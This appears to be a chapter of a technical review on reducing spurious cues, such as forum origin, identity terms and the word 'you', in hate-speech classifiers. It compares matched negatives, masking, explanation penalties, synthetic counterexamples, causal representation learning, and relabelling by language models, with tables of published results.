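The most direct way to break a link between a subject and the hateful label is to add harmless text about the same subject. In the earlier example of a hateful forum, 97% of the comments about weight were labeled hateful. If weight were as common a subject in the negative examples as in the forum, that share would fall to 50%, and the subject would no longer predict the label. Support forums can therefore serve as matched negatives. Removing harmless comments about Wikipedia business corrected the opposite imbalance. Other repairs keep the same sample and change the text, the training or the labels.

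### White supremacist forums with matched negatives

Yoder, Diab and colleagues (2023), in *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language*, tried to make forum-of-origin labels work by choosing both classes carefully. They targeted white supremacist ideology, which overlaps with hate speech but also includes posts that glorify Nazism without attacking anyone. Forum labels suit this target better than they suit hate speech, because phrases such as "white power" express the ideology with or without an attack.

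The positive examples came from a collection of 4.3 million posts, including posts from Stormfront and similar sites, posts by 4chan users who had chosen Nazi or Confederate flags, tweets from organisations listed as hate groups, manifestos, and leaked chats. Yoder and colleagues expected much of this to be ordinary chatter, so they filtered it. They left out sections such as Stormfront's "Computer Talk", dropped posts of ten words or fewer, and sorted the rest into 30 topics with a topic model. One of them read 20 posts from each topic, and they kept the six topics that most often expressed white supremacist beliefs. After sampling, 118,842 posts remained. They chose six topics because that number gave the best results on their test datasets, so their scores are probably a little too high.

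They matched the 159,019 neutral examples to the positive ones by type of platform, subject and, where possible, year. Comments from r/politics and r/Europe matched the forum posts, random Discord messages matched the chats, and news stories matched the articles. For the tweets, they searched Twitter for words used in the white supremacist tweets, leaving out the derogatory ones.

They also added 87,807 anti-racist texts from forums such as r/racism and r/BlackLivesMatter, from tweets by anti-racist organisations and from blogs. White supremacists and anti-racists both write about minorities, but with opposite attitudes, so the anti-racist texts are counterexamples to the rule that naming a minority signals white supremacy.

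### Results on human labels

Yoder and colleagues tested their classifier on three datasets of posts that people had labelled, and on 1,798 quotes from offline propaganda that two of the researchers labelled. They did not test it on held-out posts labelled according to their source, because they reasoned that it could score well on those by learning the quirks of particular sites, such as the differences between 4chan and Reddit, without recognising white supremacy.

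The share of white supremacist examples ranged from 1.8% to 92% across these datasets, so the researchers reported ROC AUC, which does not depend on that share. The AUC for rejected news comments is the same measure, and guessing gives 50 in both cases.

The anti-racist texts reduced false alarms. On 762 harmless HateCheck sentences that mention minorities, accuracy was 69.2%, up from 60.5% for a classifier trained on a similar number of negative examples that were all neutral. The better classifier still wrongly flagged almost a third of the sentences. Because all the sentences were harmless, some of the gain could come from flagging less text of every kind, including hate speech. Mean ROC AUC on the other four datasets fell slightly, from 84.3 to 82.8.

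Human labels helped too. Yoder and colleagues added about 11,500 human-labelled posts, repeating each five times because there were so few. The table shows ROC AUC on datasets that contributed no human labels to training.

| Training labels | Tweets (Alatawi) | 4chan, 8chan and r/The_Donald | Tweets (Siegel) | Propaganda quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 55.2 | 82.0 | 84.7 | 68.5 |
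| Source labels only | 71.0 | 87.8 | 87.3 | 85.1 |
| Both | 70.0 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 89.2 |

The average is 72.6 with human labels alone, 82.8 with source labels alone and 84.5 with both. This is the best evidence that a classifier can learn something from platform-derived labels that holds on other data. The low scores on the first set of tweets may be partly due to its labels, since its annotators agreed only slightly more than chance. But a large collection of forum posts is not always necessary. An earlier model trained only on those 1,999 tweets scored 89.1 on the propaganda quotes, almost the same as the best classifier in the table.

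### What matching leaves in place

Matching posts by year and subject prevents a classifier from relying on the news of a particular year or on whether a post is about politics. But the white supremacist forum posts came from Stormfront, 4chan and similar sites, while the neutral ones came from Reddit, so each site's slang, habits and writing style still predict the label. In Khalid and Srinivasan's study, writing style was enough to identify Reddit, Voat and 4chan forums. Length may be another cue, since the totals that Yoder and colleagues report give averages of about 90 words for the white supremacist posts, 54 for the neutral ones and 64 for the anti-racist ones.

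The subjects also match only roughly. The filter kept posts about antisemitism, anti-Black racism and European politics, and r/politics and r/Europe presumably contain much less discussion of Jewish people than those posts do. The filter may have strengthened the link between identity terms and the label, which makes the anti-racist counterexamples more important.

Taking both classes from the same platform removes some of these differences. In *Distinguishing In-Groups and Onlookers by Language Use*, Minot, Trujillo and colleagues (2022) found seven pairs of subreddits in which members of one discuss a subject and members of the other discuss the first group or take an opposing view. For example, r/NoNewNormal opposed pandemic restrictions, and r/CovIdiots mocked people who opposed them. In another pair, r/TheBluePill satirised r/TheRedPill.

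Minot and colleagues labelled each user by the forum they took part in, and dropped users whose comments were unpopular there to exclude hostile visitors. They trained classifiers to predict a user's forum from all the comments that user had made in it. The better classifier had a precision and recall of about 0.75 for the pandemic pair and between about 0.65 and 0.9 for the others. Differences in topic alone could not explain these results, because both forums in a pair discussed much the same things.

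The same design could help with forum nicknames, which ordinary matching does not affect. In the invented dataset introduced at the start, the nickname appears in 400 forum comments and 4 random ones, so 99% of the comments containing it are labelled hateful. If the negative examples came instead from a forum whose members complain about the hateful one, the nickname might appear in 300 of them, and the share would fall to 57%.

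However, Minot and colleagues' classifier separates a group's members from its onlookers, not hateful comments from harmless ones. Its strongest cues for r/NoNewNormal included "media", "doomer" and "trump", and those for r/CovIdiots included "idiots" and "5g". People who watch an objectionable group often insult it, so if their comments were the only negative examples, a hate-speech classifier could learn to treat insults as a sign of harmless text.

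### Deleting and masking words

Researchers can remove known misleading words from the training text. Ramponi and Tonelli compared deleting such words with masking them, which means replacing them all with the same artificial word. They used four human-labelled datasets, from Reddit, Twitter, the social network Gab and Stormfront. To find the spurious words, they ranked words and word fragments by PMI, averaged over the four platforms, and two annotators sorted the top 200 into authentic and spurious.

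Masking should work better than deletion because deleting "Muslim" from a hateful sentence may lead the network to associate the hateful label with the remaining words. With masking, it can instead associate the label with the artificial word, which never appears in the test data.

They trained BERT on data from each of the four platforms and tested it on the other three. The table gives averages over the 12 combinations of training and test platform, calculated from their results. The F1 score is the average for the hateful and harmless classes, and the false-positive rate covers only harmless texts that contain identity terms.

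| Change to the training text | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Identity terms deleted | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Identity terms masked | 62.0 | 11.8% |
| Other spurious words deleted | 63.9 | 25.6% |
| Other spurious words masked | 63.9 | 23.2% |

Masking identity terms halved the false alarms and lowered the F1 score by two points. It requires only a short list of words and no new labels. Some loss of accuracy is expected because hate speech often names its target.

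Masking the other spurious words, such as "people" and "country", had almost no effect, but this was a weak test. Ramponi and Tonelli had chosen datasets whose collectors avoided keyword searches, so strong false cues like "football" were unlikely. Averaging over four platforms also lowered the ranking of words that mattered on only one of them, such as the retweet marker "RT" or a forum's nickname. Deleting a nickname would surely stop a classifier from relying on it, but the fake-news classifier still worked without its 1,000 strongest words, which suggests that a classifier might still rely on other features that identify the source.

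### Penalising reliance on identity terms

Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, kept the identity terms but trained the network not to rely on them by themselves. Training normally minimises a quantity L′ that measures how wrong the predictions are. They minimised

L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

instead, where the sum covers the identity terms in a text and φ(w) is the change in the hate score when the program hides the word w. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. If hiding "Muslim" lowers the score by 2 and α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4. Halving the network's reliance on the word cuts the penalty to 0.1.

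The simpler version, occlusion, hides the word and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The fuller version, sampling and occlusion, also replaces the neighbouring words with various alternatives and averages the results. This measures the word's effect apart from its context, so the network can still learn that a group's name followed by an insult is hateful.

The table shows the results for human-labelled posts from Gab. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment with the original code, and their result is the second figure in each cell. The news test is *New York Times* text that mentions the same groups, and all of it counts as harmless.

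| Training method | F1 on Gab (original / repeat) | Accuracy on news (original / repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 / 60.1 | 77.8 / 70.5 |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 / 57.8 | 89.8 / 84.4 |
| Penalty, occlusion | 64.1 / 56.5 | 89.4 / 90.2 |
| Penalty, sampling and occlusion | 69.5 / 64.2 | 83.2 / 74.6 |

Both teams found the same trade-off. Deleting the terms or using the simpler penalty prevented far more false alarms on news text than the fuller penalty did, but made the classifier worse on Gab. The fuller penalty kept or improved the Gab score, but it raised accuracy on news by only about 5 points in the original study and 4 in the replication, no more than the typical variation between training runs.

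The results for Stormfront are less consistent. With the fuller penalty, accuracy on news rose from 92.3% to 95.4% in the original but fell from 91.9% to 90.9% in the repeat. Two of Purohit and colleagues' conclusions don't match their tables, which are more reliable. They list the Stormfront improvement among the claims they reproduced, and they say they could not reproduce the claim that the fuller penalty has higher recall than deletion on Gab, although their figures show recall rising from 56% to 66%.

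The main drawback is longer training time. In the original paper, one pass through the data took 5 minutes with ordinary BERT, about 13 with the simpler penalty and 19 with the fuller one.

A newer and broader test by Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, supports the general approach. They trained classifiers on human-labelled comments and compared how the classifiers treated different races, genders and religions. No conventional method of reducing bias improved every measure. For race, adding copies of each comment with the group changed cut the average effect of swapping the group from 3.2 percentage points to 0.5, but widened the gaps between groups in false positives and in missed toxic comments. Penalties like Kennedy and colleagues' consistently narrowed the gap in missed toxic comments, often with little or no loss of accuracy.

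In principle, the same penalty could apply to a forum's nickname. Someone would still have to list the words, and the penalty would not affect cues that nobody had noticed.

### Sentence patterns and artificial counterexamples

In *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023) automatically searched nine hate-speech datasets for misleading cues. They found more than 80 identity terms using pointwise mutual information (PMI) and a program that recognises names. To find longer patterns, they used a program that infers how phrases fit together in the training text, then selected the constructions that occurred most often with the hateful label. One example is "The wall is", which people on political forums often use when arguing about the US border.

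They then measured how much each pattern affected the scores of a classifier trained on the dataset where they had found it, and subtracted its average effect across the classifiers trained on all nine datasets. A sign of hate should affect all the classifiers, but an artifact should affect mainly one. This would be a good way to test whether a forum's nickname is an artifact, if a researcher had datasets from several forums. For most of the sentence patterns, the difference was below 0.2, where 1 is the full range of the hate score. The patterns were correlated with the label but had little effect on the classifiers' scores.

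Zhang and colleagues first trained one network on all nine datasets, with a separate output for each, which raised the average F1 score from 75.3 to 84.0. They then used the language model GPT-3 to write harmless sentences containing identity terms and to paraphrase sentences to remove the suspicious patterns. Classifiers trained on the different datasets voted on whether each new sentence was harmless. Adding the sentences that passed raised the score to 86.4, compared with 85.3 for deleting misleading words and 84.6 for masking them.

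Most of the gain therefore came from combining datasets, which gives the network more examples and more varied ones. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) similarly found that a language model trained on many hate-speech datasets together did better than models trained on each one separately, even though the datasets' labels conflict.

The gain from the artificial sentences on the nine datasets is more trustworthy than the larger gain on a special test set, where the score rose from 82.5 to 88.5. GPT-3 had also written the harmless half of that test set, while the hateful half came from another source. A classifier could therefore do well on it by treating GPT-3's writing style as a sign of harmlessness.

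### Hiding the platform from the classifier

*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theory that the platform influences a hateful writer's motivation, choice of target and style, which together produce the text. The paper's system, CADET, represents each post with separate sets of numbers for motivation, target, style and context, and predicts hate from the motivation set.

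During training, one part of the network is trained to predict the context from the other three sets of numbers, and the rest is trained to prevent this. CADET also switches the style in a post's internal representation between explicit and implicit, and penalises any change in the prediction. It needs labels for style as well as hate, and its training balances nine objectives, which the researchers had to introduce in stages.

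They trained it on explicit hate and tested it on implicit hate, such as sarcasm and stereotypes, in four datasets. It averaged an F1 score of 0.815, compared with 0.70 for the best other method. When trained on implicit hate and tested on explicit hate, it was barely better than ordinary BERT or RoBERTa on two of the datasets. On a third, AbuseEval, the paper's table gives 0.99 but its text gives 0.90.

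It is unclear how much of this comes from the causal theory. On AbuseEval, removing the objective that keeps predictions the same when the style changes lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.75. But removing that objective and six others lowered it only to 0.89, well above the 0.65 of an ordinary RoBERTa, the network CADET is built on. Other details of the design or training may explain much of CADET's advantage on AbuseEval.

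These tests also varied the style of the hate but not the platform, since the training and test posts came from the same dataset. Hiding the platform from the network could be useful for moderation labels, but it makes no sense when all of the positive examples and none of the negative ones come from one forum. The forum then matches the label exactly, so removing information about the forum also removes the information needed to predict the label.

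### Relabelling by language models

A language model could relabel every comment, replacing the forum label. This costs far less than human annotation, and some researchers already use language models to override human labels. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a system that finds training examples that contribute to a classifier's mistakes, relabels them with GPT-4o, and changes the human label if GPT-4o's label differs.

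Human labels contain errors. A classifier disagreed with the human label on 597 of the 1,922 test posts in *HateXplain*. When *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) examined those 597 posts, two reviewers judged 335 of the labels problematic. The reviewers looked only at disagreements, which they knew to be suspect, so this count may exaggerate the problem.

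But language models make systematic errors of their own. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared seven language models with the judgements of crowd workers, mainly on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among non-toxic comments, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly labelled 12% as toxic when they didn't contain "you" or a related word, and 51% when they contained four or more such words. For a single crowd worker, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

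Haiku's rate rose from 8% to 43% even among comments that no worker had marked as toxic or insulting in any way, so the models were probably not detecting rudeness that the crowd had missed. Changing "you" to "they" lowered the rate, and the reverse change raised it. A classifier trained on Haiku's labels would therefore tend to learn "you" as a cue for toxicity, so relabelling would have replaced one artifact with another.

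This error can reverse a research finding. People say "you" more often deep in a thread, where they are replying to one another. With each level of reply, the share of toxic comments falls by 0.12 percentage points according to the crowd's labels but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Changing every "you" to the third person removed two thirds of the distortion. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the distortion worse, and so did showing it the parent comment or letting it reason for longer.

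The effect was smaller for hate speech. Yue and Vance also used human-labelled posts from Reddit and Gab that researchers had found by searching for hate keywords. When asked about hate speech, Haiku flagged non-hateful posts containing "you" more often than those without it, by 3 points on Reddit and 6 on Gab. Hate fell with each level of reply by 2.5 and 2.0 points in the human labels, but by only about half as much in Haiku's (1.2 and 1.0). When Haiku was asked about toxicity instead, its labels showed a slight rise on Gab.

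High agreement with human labels does not rule out this kind of error. Yue and Vance prove that a model could reach 0.9 on Cohen's kappa and still produce anything from a fall of 1.3 points per level to a rise of 1.65, depending on where its errors are. The usual correction for false positives and missed cases assumes that they are equally common everywhere, and it would have increased Haiku's false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points.

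Language models are not good at checking for bias either. Wang and colleagues asked the small model Qwen3-4B which of its 4,000 predictions relied on bias or stereotypes. It flagged 86, and these changed less than the others when the researchers swapped the group mentioned. A much larger model did better, but not as well as a simple measure of how strongly each prediction depended on identity terms.

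A more reliable approach is to have the language model label the whole collection and people label a random sample, then use the sample to correct the model's estimate. Suppose a model labels 15% of a forum's comments as hateful. In a random sample of 500 comments, the model flags 75 as hateful, but people find 45. The model's figure is 6 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the forum is 9%. This works however bad the model is, because the sample measures its actual error, but a worse model requires a larger sample for the same precision.

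Yue and Vance improve on this by having people read more of the comments that most influence the finding and are hardest to predict. They record each comment's chance of selection so they can correct for the uneven sample. In their simulations, about a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend in the collection of 1.25 million comments.
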